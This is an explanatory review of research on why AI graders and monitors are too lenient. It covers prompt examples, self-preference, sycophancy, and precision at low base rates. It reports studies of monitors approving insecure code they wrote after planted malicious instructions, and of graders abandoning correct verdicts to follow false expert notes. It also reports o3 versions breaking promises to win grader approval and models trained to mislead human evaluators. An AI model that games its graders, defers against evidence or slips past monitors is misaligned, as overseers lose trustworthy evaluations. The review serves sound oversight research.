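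Longer reasoning helps less than a stronger model. When Andrade and colleagues had their baseline grader write out its reasoning before its verdict, its catch rate rose from 44% to 47% on web tasks and from 60% to 63% on desktop tasks. A built-in reasoning mode raised these rates to 55% and 73%. For Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the reasoning mode added only two points overall. Andrade and colleagues found that graders often used the extra text to rationalise a flawed run instead of checking it.

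Sun and colleagues found that more reasoning helps less as graders improve. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points for the weakest model they tested it on and by 0.4 points for the strongest. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest setting.

Using a larger grader does not reliably reduce leniency either. On three outside benchmarks, general-purpose Qwen models remained lenient at every size from 30 billion to 397 billion parameters. Andrade and colleagues found that leniency was worse toward runs by stronger agents. An unchanged grader that was adequate for last year's agent may therefore become more lenient as the agent improves and its failures look more like successes.

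Lack of knowledge probably does not fully explain the leniency. When asked before they saw the run, the same models often sensibly described what a task required, but then accepted a run that did not meet that description.

### Examples in the prompt

Developers often put a few examples in a grader's prompt, each with an output and the correct verdict. Language models tend to be influenced by the proportion of each verdict in these examples as well as by their content. If most of the examples are acceptances, the grader may accept more outputs, both good and bad.

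In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested this with a small grader, Llama 3.1 8B, that compared answers to questions about videos with reference answers. They kept the same 200 answers from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, and changed only the four examples in the grader's prompt. Two people labelled every answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled the 58 disagreements. The human consensus accepted 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers.

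The next table gives the acceptance rates, with miss and false alarm rates worked out from the published error counts.

| Verdicts in the four examples | NExT-QA: accepted | Miss / false alarm | MSVD-QA: accepted | Miss / false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accept, 3 reject | 58.0% | 38% / 27% | 64.0% | 42% / 24% |
| 2 accept, 2 reject | 55.5% | 46% / 37% | 61.5% | 48% / 31% |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (another set) | 55.0% | 38% / 32% | 66.0% | 44% / 21% |
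| 3 accept, 1 reject | 86.0% | 76% / 6% | 83.0% | 71% / 10% |

With acceptance-heavy examples, the grader accepted 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points more than the human consensus on the two datasets. Rejection-heavy examples had no matching effect. The acceptance-heavy examples changed almost entirely the grader's threshold for accepting. Its d′, a measure of how well it separates acceptable from unacceptable items, was about 0.8 on the first dataset and 0.7 on the second, within the range for the other three sets of examples.

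Ahmad and colleagues propose that the grader already leaned toward acceptance, so examples that were mostly acceptances strengthened that lean, while examples that were mostly rejections first had to cancel it. The table is consistent with an existing lean, since the miss rate exceeds the false alarm rate even with balanced examples. But the researchers did not record the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no", which would have tested the idea directly, so their explanation for the asymmetry is conjecture. A stronger skew toward rejection might still lower acceptance.

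The effect was tested with only one small grader and a single set of examples in each direction. The acceptance-heavy set also had a different mix of question types from the others. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain such a large jump, because the grader's acceptance rate differed by only about nine points between question types. They also compared prompts containing a single example, and acceptance rates were 5 and 7 points higher when the example was an accepted one than when it was a rejected one. This is weak support for the effect, because on the first dataset the choice of example alone could move the rate by 18 points.

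The remedy is to balance the verdicts in the examples, which takes no extra work. With balanced examples, the grader's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human consensus, but its individual verdicts were still poor. Its agreement with the consensus, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was between 0.17 and 0.36, compared with about 0.69 between the two human annotators.

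Skewed examples cannot explain the leniency of the graders of computer-use runs, because Sun and colleagues' grading prompt contained no worked examples at all.

### Instructions that let missing evidence pass

If grading instructions list forbidden errors but not what an answer must contain, a grader that follows them literally can accept an answer that doesn't address the question. For example, a grader might be told to reject any answer that makes a false claim about a drug's side effects. An answer about the wrong drug makes no claim about the right one, so the grader would accept it.

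Graders have many opportunities to make the same mistake when they judge agent runs. In one of Andrade and colleagues' examples, the task was to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. The agent searched and put the first result in the cart. The grader accepted the run, although the agent had neither sorted the results by price nor completed the purchase. In another example, the grader accepted an answer that nothing in the run supported.

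These examples show that graders pass runs without the necessary evidence, but they don't show that the instructions caused this. Sun and colleagues' prompt closed several of the gaps. Besides the rule against unsupported answers, it told graders to fail any run that lacked a required answer or was permanently blocked by an outside obstacle. Most of the graders were still lenient. There are no results for the prompt without these rules, so we can't tell how many more failures the graders would have missed.

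The closest thing to a test is a comparison of the verdicts a grader can choose from. When Andrade and colleagues' baseline grader could choose only "success" or "failure", it caught 36% of failures on web tasks. Adding "partial success", which they counted as a failure, raised the catch rate to 47% and left the false alarm rate at 10%. On desktop tasks, the same change raised the catch rate only from 61% to 63%, and the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 3%. Graders apparently often label an unfinished run a success when the only alternative is to call it an outright failure.

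More detailed criteria did not produce the same benefit. When the grader received criteria that people had written for the benchmark, its catch rate on web tasks rose from 47% to 53%, but its false alarm rate rose from 10% to 17%. Youden's J barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.36.

An evaluation also needs a rule for counting missing verdicts. Jain and colleagues took a majority vote among fourteen graders on whether programming feedback was valid. Feedback counted as valid only if at least eight graders called it valid, so a missing label had the same effect as a vote against. The resulting estimates of how much of a model's feedback was valid were off by up to 14.8 points. After the researchers repaired most of the missing labels, the largest error fell to 4.8 points. Treating missing labels as "invalid" made the results too harsh, and treating them as "valid" would have made them too lenient.

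### Preference for one's own outputs

Many studies report that models favour their own outputs when grading. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. All eight favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other models did. Telling the models who had written each answer weakened the effect slightly, by 0.09 places.

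Because the comparison holds the answer fixed, a model is not counted as biased just for writing good answers. But some answer always comes first in a ranking, so the result does not show that any model would pass a bad answer of its own.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured something closer to leniency. Twelve models gave yes/no verdicts on whether outputs met specific criteria, and ordinary code determined the correct verdicts. The study divided each grader's miss rate on its own outputs by its miss rate on outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

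On a benchmark of simple instructions, such as a ban on commas, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two clearly so. The highest were about 1.5 for GPT-5, which was very uncertain, and 1.3 for two other models. On programming problems, most ratios were clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. But 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on these problems were correct, and its ratio was large because it was divided by a very low miss rate on other models' code.

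#### Favouritism or uncertainty

A model that answers a question wrongly probably also has trouble seeing that the answer is wrong. It might accept the same mistake from any author, but a simple comparison would still make it look biased toward itself. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. When a grader had answered a question wrongly, they measured how often it preferred its own wrong answer to a better one. They then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer, measured again, and counted only the difference between the two rates as favouritism.

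The control removed much of the apparent effect when they repeated four earlier experiments. On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own wrong answers with a probability of 33.5%, but the probability for other models' wrong answers was 7.6 points higher. On general requests, Qwen2.5 32B's preference fell from 22.3% to 11.9 points but was still clear.

About half of the results lost statistical significance. The introduction attributes 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the graders' uncertainty, but the abstract uses the same number for the results that remained significant, so the exact share is unclear. Either way, some of the apparent favouritism comes from difficulty in finding flaws. Pombal and colleagues say their effect persists after they control for difficulty and grader quality.

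Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed another possible cause, the familiarity of a model's own writing style. Ten models each picked sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, so no prose was involved, and then rated the sets from 1 to 7. After controls for set quality and grader severity, and without two graders that gave nearly everything the same score, the models showed practically no preference for their own sets. But a set scored about 0.4 points higher when labeled "your own selection" than when labeled "another language model", regardless of who had chosen it.

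These studies suggest that models favor their own answers when authorship is hidden largely because the style is familiar and because a model tends to miss the same errors when grading as when writing. They don't show how much of this preference would remain without those two causes.

#### Monitors that review their own actions

A monitor's rating of an action depends more on where the action appears in the conversation than on a statement about who took it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the correctness or risk of code and computer actions. They presented the same action either in a user message in a fresh conversation or in the model's own earlier turn. Models tended to rate it as safer and more correct when it appeared in their own turn.

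In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve insecure code that a model wrote after following malicious instructions planted in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the disclosure was its own previous action.

The effect is more than a shift in threshold, because the model also gets worse at telling correct code from incorrect code. Khullar and colleagues measured this by the probability that a correct piece of code gets a better rating than an incorrect one. That probability was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the model rated its own code in a later turn, and 0.89 when it did so in the same turn. Ratings rose more for incorrect code than for correct code. The probability stayed at 0.99 when a model rated another model's code, even in the self-review format.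 A test on a fixed set of other models' outputs would therefore not detect the problem.

Simply stating that the model had written the code usually changed ratings by less than half a point out of 10. The label effect that Chae and colleagues found was also small, at 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The two results are compatible if labels have a modest effect and a model's own earlier turn has a large one.

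The effective remedy for the bias is to move the action into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. More reasoning did not reliably reduce it. For ordinary graders, Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of five models from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

Using a different model as the grader avoids self-preference but does not make the grader strict. Andrade and colleagues found leniency toward agents from unrelated model families. In *Play Favorites* (2025), models gave each other's outputs average scores mostly between 0.90 and 1.0, though some of the high scores may have been deserved. Self-preference can add to leniency, but most of the leniency seems to have other causes.

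### Writing down the requirements first

A grader may be able to describe what success requires but fail to apply that standard after reading a plausible run. One remedy is to have it describe the requirements before it reads the run. In the version Andrade and colleagues call "self-grounded verification", the model first gets the task and the opening screenshot and describes what a good run should do. It then gets the whole run and judges it with that description in the prompt.

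They tried the method on fourteen models or model settings. The table gives the miss rate and false alarm rate for five of them.

| Grader | One step: miss / false alarm | Two steps: miss / false alarm | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% / 4% | 35% / 8% | 0.36 → 0.57 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56% / 8% | 46% / 11% | 0.36 → 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% / 6% | 24% / 12% | 0.49 → 0.64 |
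| GPT-4.1 | 36% / 10% | 22% / 13% | 0.54 → 0.65 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 22% / 14% | 13% / 15% | 0.64 → 0.72 |

The catch rate and J rose for all fourteen, the catch rate by up to 25 points. The false alarm rate usually rose too, but some of the new false alarms are arguably correct verdicts. The benchmark's scripts pass an agent that buys the first search result if it happens to be the cheapest, while a grader that requires a price comparison will reject that run.

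The improvement also helped agents complete more tasks. On web tasks, an agent completed 45% alone, 46% with feedback from an ordinary grader during the task, and 54% with feedback from a two-step grader. For another agent on desktop tasks, the figures were 22%, 24% and 27%. On the web tasks, using the ordinary grader raised the total amount of text processed to 1.5 times that of the agent alone, and using the two-step grader raised it to 2.2 times.

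It is less certain why the method works. Andrade and colleagues suggest that requirements written in advance are an impartial reference because the run cannot have influenced them. Requirements written by a weaker model, or by one from another family, also helped, which fits this explanation. But the graders in these tests did not see the agents' own prose, so the results do not show how well the method works when an agent ends its run by falsely claiming success.

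### Training on labelled failures

Sun and colleagues built their OS-Shepherd graders to correct that mistake. Human labels would have cost too much, so they had several strong AI graders judge a large collection of runs and kept only those on which nearly all the graders agreed. This gave 96,600 training examples, 41% of them failures. They trained two Qwen3.5 models on these examples, then added a short stage of reinforcement learning on about 3,100 harder runs. Most of these were failures that looked like successes, which the trained model misjudged on its standard attempt but got right on some repeated attempts.

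Each cell in the next table shows the miss rate, then the false alarm rate.

| Grader | All runs | Hard runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 40.1% / 1.1% | 85.9% / 2.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 14.0% / 13.4% | 42.4% / 33.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B before training | 25.5% / 7.6% | 63.1% / 16.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 13.8% / 15.0% | 39.9% / 31.4% |

Training removed the lean almost completely on the full set, but mostly by moving the threshold. For the larger model, d′ was about 2.1 before and after training. For the smaller one, it fell from about 2.5 to 2.2, although the first figure is unreliable because it depends on only about five false alarms. J still rose from 0.59 to 0.73 for the smaller model and from 0.67 to 0.71 for the larger. Sun and colleagues similarly report that the reinforcement-learning stage changed the kind of errors the model made, not how many.

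A balanced threshold is still valuable in a grader whose verdicts serve as training rewards. Judging the full set with the smaller model cost $1.36, compared with about $45 for GPT-5.5 and $86 for Claude Opus 4.8. The change also persisted on three benchmarks not used in training. On two of them, where most runs had succeeded, OS-Shepherd-9B caught far more failures than any general Qwen grader.

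However, the training labels come from AI graders that share a tendency to accept false successes, so a failure that fooled all of them would enter the training data as a success. Requiring near-unanimity removes the runs on which graders disagree, but not the errors they share.

### Majority voting and the minority veto

A majority vote of graders is more accurate than a single grader when each is right more often than not and their errors are independent. Lenient graders can fail both conditions.

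If a grader has a 40% chance of catching a failure, a majority vote of five independent verdicts has a 32% chance, so voting makes the result worse. In Andrade and colleagues' tests, a single verdict on a failed web run was right 48% of the time on average, so voting had little effect. It moved the catch rate from 47% to 48% on web tasks and from 63% to 62% on desktop tasks.

The errors are not independent either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had models choose the better of two answers and estimated how strongly each model's errors were correlated across repeated votes. On one benchmark the correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.97, where 1 would mean every vote repeats the same mistake. One small model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have with independent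 errors.

Sun and colleagues found similar limits for graders of computer-use runs. A vote among the best three was only about one point more accurate than the best one alone. Graders from the same family agreed with each other barely more than graders from different families did, so mixing families offers little protection against shared errors. On 99% of runs, at least one grader in the pool gave the right verdict. This is weak evidence that the graders are accurate, because a pool with one grader that accepts everything and one that rejects everything would reach 100%.

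Because graders err mostly toward acceptance, another option is to let a minority of them reject an item. Jain and colleagues tried a "minority veto", which rejects a piece of feedback if at least four of the fourteen graders reject it. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. It also worked well when labels were missing, because a missing label does not count as a vote to reject.

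The veto still let through more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback. Its d′ is about 1.2, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.1, so the fourteen graders together separated valid feedback from invalid little better than Gemini did alone.

Jain and colleagues nevertheless call the veto the best of their voting rules, because they chose the number four to minimise the error in each model's overall score, where wrong rejections can offset wrong acceptances. Among 1,000 pieces of feedback, 75 of them invalid, the veto would wrongly accept about 52 and wrongly reject about 42, so the estimated share of valid feedback would be off by only one percentage point. In their data, the largest error for any model was 2.8 points. A team comparing models could accept that, provided it has human labels to choose the number of votes. The offsetting errors don't help a student who receives one of the 52 invalid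 pieces of feedback.

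## Is leniency a form of sycophancy?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with a person's stated or implied view against the evidence. *Check My Work?* (2025) measured it in a simulated classroom, where a student mentioned a possible answer before the model gave its own. The accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student's answer was wrong and rose by up to 14.7 points when it was right. The same deference probably produces both changes, but only the fall is sycophancy, because agreeing with a correct student is not a fault.

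A grader can be lenient even when nobody has expressed a view for it to agree with. The argument that leniency and sycophancy share a source has two steps. First, training on human preferences rewards a model for agreeing with its user. Second, this habit carries over to grading, because an output that looks finished implies that it is good, and the grader agrees with that too. The first step has a clear mechanism, but the second rests mostly on analogy.

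### How preference training can reward agreement

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that get a high reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this process increases the model's agreement with a user's false belief.

The reward model usually assumes that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

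P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

The relevant comparisons are between an answer that agrees with the false belief and one that corrects it. For each pair, the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that people choose the agreeing answer. If the assumed formula fits people's choices, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds are positive.

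Agreement can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose people prefer the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, but prefer the correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The log-odds of preferring agreement are about +0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth. Their average is slightly negative, so the learned reward would favour correction on average.

Training then shifts probability toward answers with high rewards. In the idealised case, it multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), where β is the strength of the training, and rescales the results to add up to one. If every agreeing answer earns one unit more than every correcting answer, the odds of agreement are multiplied by e^β. A model that agreed with a false belief 20% of the time would agree 40% of the time at β = 1 and 65% at β = 2. A model that never agreed with it would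 stay at zero, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models meet the condition, using questions in which a user expressed a mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers earned the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Drawing more answers and keeping the one with the highest reward made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Preference training can therefore make sycophancy more or less common, depending on the question.

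### How much sycophancy preference training adds

The mechanism is sound, but it may contribute little to sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using benchmarks for giving up a correct answer under pushback, echoing a user's opinions and protecting a user's self-image. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The stage before it was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and by the end of that stage the models had already reached at least 92% of the score they had after preference training.

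That result does not fully rule out preference training as a cause. Stronger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so some sycophancy may have come from those answers. The three models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Human preference data is similarly mixed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, rated how strongly answers in three datasets validated the user. In the dataset with the largest difference, people preferred the more validating answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%. In the dataset with the smallest difference, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for validation was often strongest where the user's claim was valid and agreement was appropriate.

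#### Rubrics that reward agreement

When an AI grader replaces human raters, its instructions can reward agreement without anyone intending it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude Opus model write grading rubrics for 20 prosocial values, such as empathy and supportiveness. The request did not mention sycophancy, yet the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, a second rubric favoured the opposite quality.

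They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, separately on each of the 40 rubrics and tested it on about 3,300 messages. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% after training on rubrics that emphasised the values, 37.9% after training on a neutral rubric, and 36.9% after training on rubrics that emphasised the opposites. The difference between the value rubrics and their opposites had the expected sign for all 20 values, and it grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 3 points after 1,000.

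The researchers had selected these values because they were likely to have this effect. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is. It also suggests a different relation between leniency and sycophancy from the one in the common-source argument. Here, a grader that is too lenient toward agreeable answers makes another model sycophantic, and the leniency comes from the grader's instructions, not its training.

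### False notes of failure and success

In ordinary grading, sycophancy and a built-in tendency to accept work usually lead to the same verdict, because the only opinion the grader sees is the agent's own claim of success. To tell them apart, a test must also show the grader an unfavourable opinion.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, did this with four graders that could use tools to inspect an agent's work, for example by querying a database. Each grader first judged a run three times, and the majority decided its verdict. It then judged the same run three more times with a note in its instructions claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion. Ordinary code supplied the correct verdicts, and the comparison counted only runs that the grader had judged correctly without the note, so every note in the comparison was false.

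A grader that deferred equally to any expert would follow a false report of success about as often as a false report of failure. A grader that generally leans toward acceptance should follow the false report of success more often. In signal detection terms, suppose a grader has a d′ of 2 and a threshold one standard deviation more lenient than neutral, and each note moves the threshold one standard deviation toward the verdict it supports. The false report of success would then overturn 68% of the grader's correct rejections, but the false report of failure only 14% of its correct acceptances.

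On four of the five datasets, the result was the reverse.

| Dataset | Correct acceptances overturned by a false report of failure | Correct rejections overturned by a false report of success |
|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | 61% | 34% |
| File tasks | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-Bench-Verified (software repairs) | 21% | 36% |

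SWE-Bench-Verified, the exception, strongly affects the pooled results because it supplied about half of the runs. With all five datasets pooled, two of the four graders followed reports of success slightly more often than reports of failure. Without SWE-Bench-Verified, all four followed reports of failure more often. Brown and colleagues suspect that the graders may have seen this well-known benchmark in training, and that the passing tests in its records make a claim of success easier to believe. Some of the smallest rates in the table may be partly noise, because taking the majority of three verdicts reduces random variation but does not remove it.

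The experiment is good evidence against the idea that graders are simply eager to approve. It does not show that these graders were balanced without a note, because it leaves out every run they had misjudged.

The pattern also fits a grader that accepts by default when it finds no flaw. An expert's report of failure can easily outweigh the grader's own failure to find a flaw, but a report of success does not explain away a specific defect the grader has found. Such a grader could be lenient on its own and still be swayed more by reports of failure than by reports of success. This is conjecture, but it would reconcile the experiment with the leniency that other researchers have measured.

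#### Deference after a correct investigation

Much of the deference was sycophancy in the strict sense. In 67% to 75% of the cases where a note overturned a correct verdict by one of the two Claude graders, the grader investigated, stated the right conclusion in its own words, and then reversed it to match the note. One grader confirmed that an agent had correctly copied all 200 customer records into a database, but then failed the run, explaining that it deferred to the expert's judgment.

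The supposed source of the opinion also mattered. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the kinds of error in a failed run. A note asserting particular errors had about twice the effect when it was attributed to a domain expert as when it was attributed to an earlier AI grader. Asking the grader to check for those errors had much less effect than asserting them.

Adding one instruction, which warned that earlier reviews might be unreliable, cut the share of correct verdicts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned from 18% to 5%. But the earlier reviews had also led the model to correct 30% of its wrong verdicts, and that share fell to 12%. A team whose earlier reviews are usually right could lose accuracy by adding this instruction.

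### Telling graders what their verdicts will lead to

A grader may also respond to what it thinks people want, even if nobody gives an opinion on the output. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested this by telling graders about the consequences of their verdicts. Three open-weight models labelled 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions. One set mentioned no consequences, and the others each gave one: retraining for low scores, permanent shutdown for low scores, or deployment to millions of users for high scores.

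The graders usually became more lenient under all three warnings. The prospect of deployment should have made them stricter if they had weighed the consequences, since wrongly passing an unsafe model would then do more harm. In the largest shift that Gupta and colleagues highlight, a reasoning model from DeepSeek flagged 33.1% of a set of subtly harmful responses without a warning and 23.3% when warned that high scores meant deployment.

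The average effect is small. Gupta and colleagues report that the share of responses flagged fell by about 3 percentage points, averaged over two safety benchmarks, but their detailed results for the same benchmarks show an average fall of only about 1.6 points (2.7 on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard). The share fell in 46 of the 72 combinations of grader, benchmark, response type and warning, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10.

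On HarmBench, the graders also flagged fewer of the harmless responses, so the change looks more like a shift in threshold than a loss of ability to tell harmful responses from harmless ones. The cause is less clear. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences has taught models to avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high, which would make the shift related to sycophancy. But every warning also added text about an important evaluation, and no condition added a neutral passage of the same length, so some of the shift might come from the extra text alone.

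A keyword search of the DeepSeek reasoning model's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so reading a grader's reasoning would be an unreliable way to detect this kind of influence. Leaving the consequences out of the grading prompt is safer and takes no extra work.

### Outputs trained to please the grader

The models being graded may also learn to please the grader, which can raise its miss rate even if the grader itself hasn't changed.

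Suppose a grader catches 60 of a model's 100 flawed outputs, and the model then trains on the grader's verdicts. Training eliminates 50 of the 60 flawed outputs the grader catches and none of the 40 it misses. The grader now misses 40 of the remaining 50, so its miss rate has risen from 40% to 80%, even though the grader is no more lenient and the model has improved.

A model could go further and learn to aim at the grader's approval itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Behaviour alone usually cannot reveal such an aim, because whenever the grader rewards good work, a model aiming for approval acts the same as one aiming to do the task well.

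The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader by training two copies of the same version on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

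| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 points, so the later version was far more sensitive to what it thought the grader rewarded. The documents for the coding tasks concerned harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. On these tasks, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. Their choices between users, leadership and a fictional law changed comparatively little.

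This behaviour resembles sycophancy, except that the model defers to its grader, possibly at the user's expense. Højmark and colleagues did not measure whether the later versions' flawed outputs were harder for a grader to reject, though that would be a natural result if the grader had weaknesses the model could learn.

#### An older experiment with human evaluators

Researchers first reported such an effect with human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer reading questions and write programs, and gave evaluators three to ten minutes to judge each item. On the reading questions, evaluators missed 41.0% of wrong answers before preference training and 65.1% after it with one reward model, and 46.7% before and 70.2% after with another. The share of faulty programs they missed rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.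 The models' share of correct work barely changed.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs might explain much of the result. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They dispute that this experiment demonstrated the effect, but not that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

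### The part that sycophancy explains

Sycophancy can explain leniency when the grader sees a favourable opinion of the work. The opinion may come from a reviewer, a user or the agent, whose confident account of its own work can persuade a grader to pass a failed run. Agents seldom report their own failures, so deference in ordinary grading will mostly push graders toward acceptance. Monitors that fail to flag answers swayed by a user's hint may also be following the hint themselves.

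Deference cannot fully explain leniency, because graders are also lenient toward runs they see without any of the agent's prose. Deference also makes graders stricter when the opinion they defer to is unfavourable, so it is not a bias toward acceptance. Some influences, such as a prompt with more accepted than rejected examples, can shift a grader's threshold even when no one has given an opinion of the output. The claim that preference training causes both sycophancy and leniency is weaker still, since much sycophancy is present before that stage and none of these experiments traced leniency through training.

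The missing experiment would measure both leniency and sycophancy in the same models. The saved versions that Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested would be a good place to start because they cover each stage of training. At each stage, researchers could measure how often the model sides with a user's false belief. They could then have the same model grade flawed and sound outputs that contain no claims about their own quality, first without a note and then with notes of failure and of success.

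If the two tendencies share a source, more sycophantic stages and models should also have thresholds further toward acceptance when there is no note. If leniency comes mainly from failing to find flaws, the threshold should instead depend on the model's skill at the task, and sycophancy should predict only how far the notes move it. The experiment would also need larger models, because the smallest may be too poor at distinguishing flawed work from sound work for their thresholds to be informative.

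## Why does a high F1 on a balanced benchmark mislead?

A monitor's precision is the probability that an output it flags is flawed, and it depends on the base rate of flaws as well as on the monitor's error rates. Most flags from a decent monitor are correct on a balanced benchmark, where half of the cases are flawed, but most are false alarms in a stream where one output in a thousand is flawed. F1 combines precision with the catch rate, so an F1 from a balanced benchmark is a poor guide to any stream in which flaws are rare.

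### Deriving precision and F1

Let π be the base rate. Flawed outputs make up a share π of the stream, and the monitor flags a fraction of them equal to its catch rate. Sound outputs make up the remaining 1 − π, and the monitor flags a fraction of them equal to its false alarm rate. Precision is the flawed share of everything it flags:

precision = π × catch rate / [π × catch rate + (1 − π) × false alarm rate]

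This is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something (a flaw) after one has seen evidence for it (a flag). The rule is easier to use with odds:

odds of a flaw after a flag = odds before the flag × (catch rate / false alarm rate)

When a monitor with a 90% catch rate and a 10% false alarm rate flags a case, the odds that the case is bad rise ninefold. Even odds, as on a balanced benchmark, become 9 to 1, but odds of 1 to 999 become only 1 to 111.

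Putting the same quantities into the formula for F1 gives:

F1 = 2π × catch rate / [π × (1 + catch rate) + (1 − π) × false alarm rate]

When π is small, the false alarms in the last term make up most of the denominator, so F1 falls toward zero no matter how high the catch rate is.

### One monitor at three base rates

The next table follows that monitor through 10,000 outputs at each of three base rates.

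| | 50% flawed | 1% flawed | 0.1% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches | 4,500 | 90 | 9 |
| Misses | 500 | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms | 500 | 990 | 999 |
| Precision | 90% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Youden's J | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Only the stream differs between the columns. The monitor is still useful despite the low F1 on the right. At a base rate of 1%, a reviewer who reads the 1,080 outputs it flags finds 90 of the 100 flaws, while one who reads 1,080 outputs chosen at random finds about 11. But a team that expected nine in ten flags to be correct will find that only one in twelve is.

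Catching more flaws barely improves precision. At a base rate of 1%, a monitor that caught every flaw would raise its precision only from 8.3% to 9.2%, whereas halving its false alarm rate would raise it to 15%. For half of its flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9% at a base rate of 1%, and to 0.09% at a base rate of 0.1%. A balanced benchmark of 1,000 cases has only 500 sound ones, and a monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.09% would usually raise no false alarms on them. The benchmark is therefore too small to reliably distinguish that monitor from one with three times the false alarm rate.

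Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect in financial data, not in AI monitoring. Their program searched stock-index futures prices for the sudden moves that follow economic announcements, and they checked its detections against official calendars. They ran it on three sets of time windows. Its precision was 100% on the set where every window contained an announcement, 91% where 82% of windows did, and 18% where 10% did. Averaging the first two results would have given an estimate of 95.5% for the third set.

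A bug made the program fire on roughly a third of ordinary windows. The set with a 100% base rate could not reveal the bug because it contained no ordinary windows, and the set with an 82% base rate contained only 36.

### Why nearly everything that passes is sound

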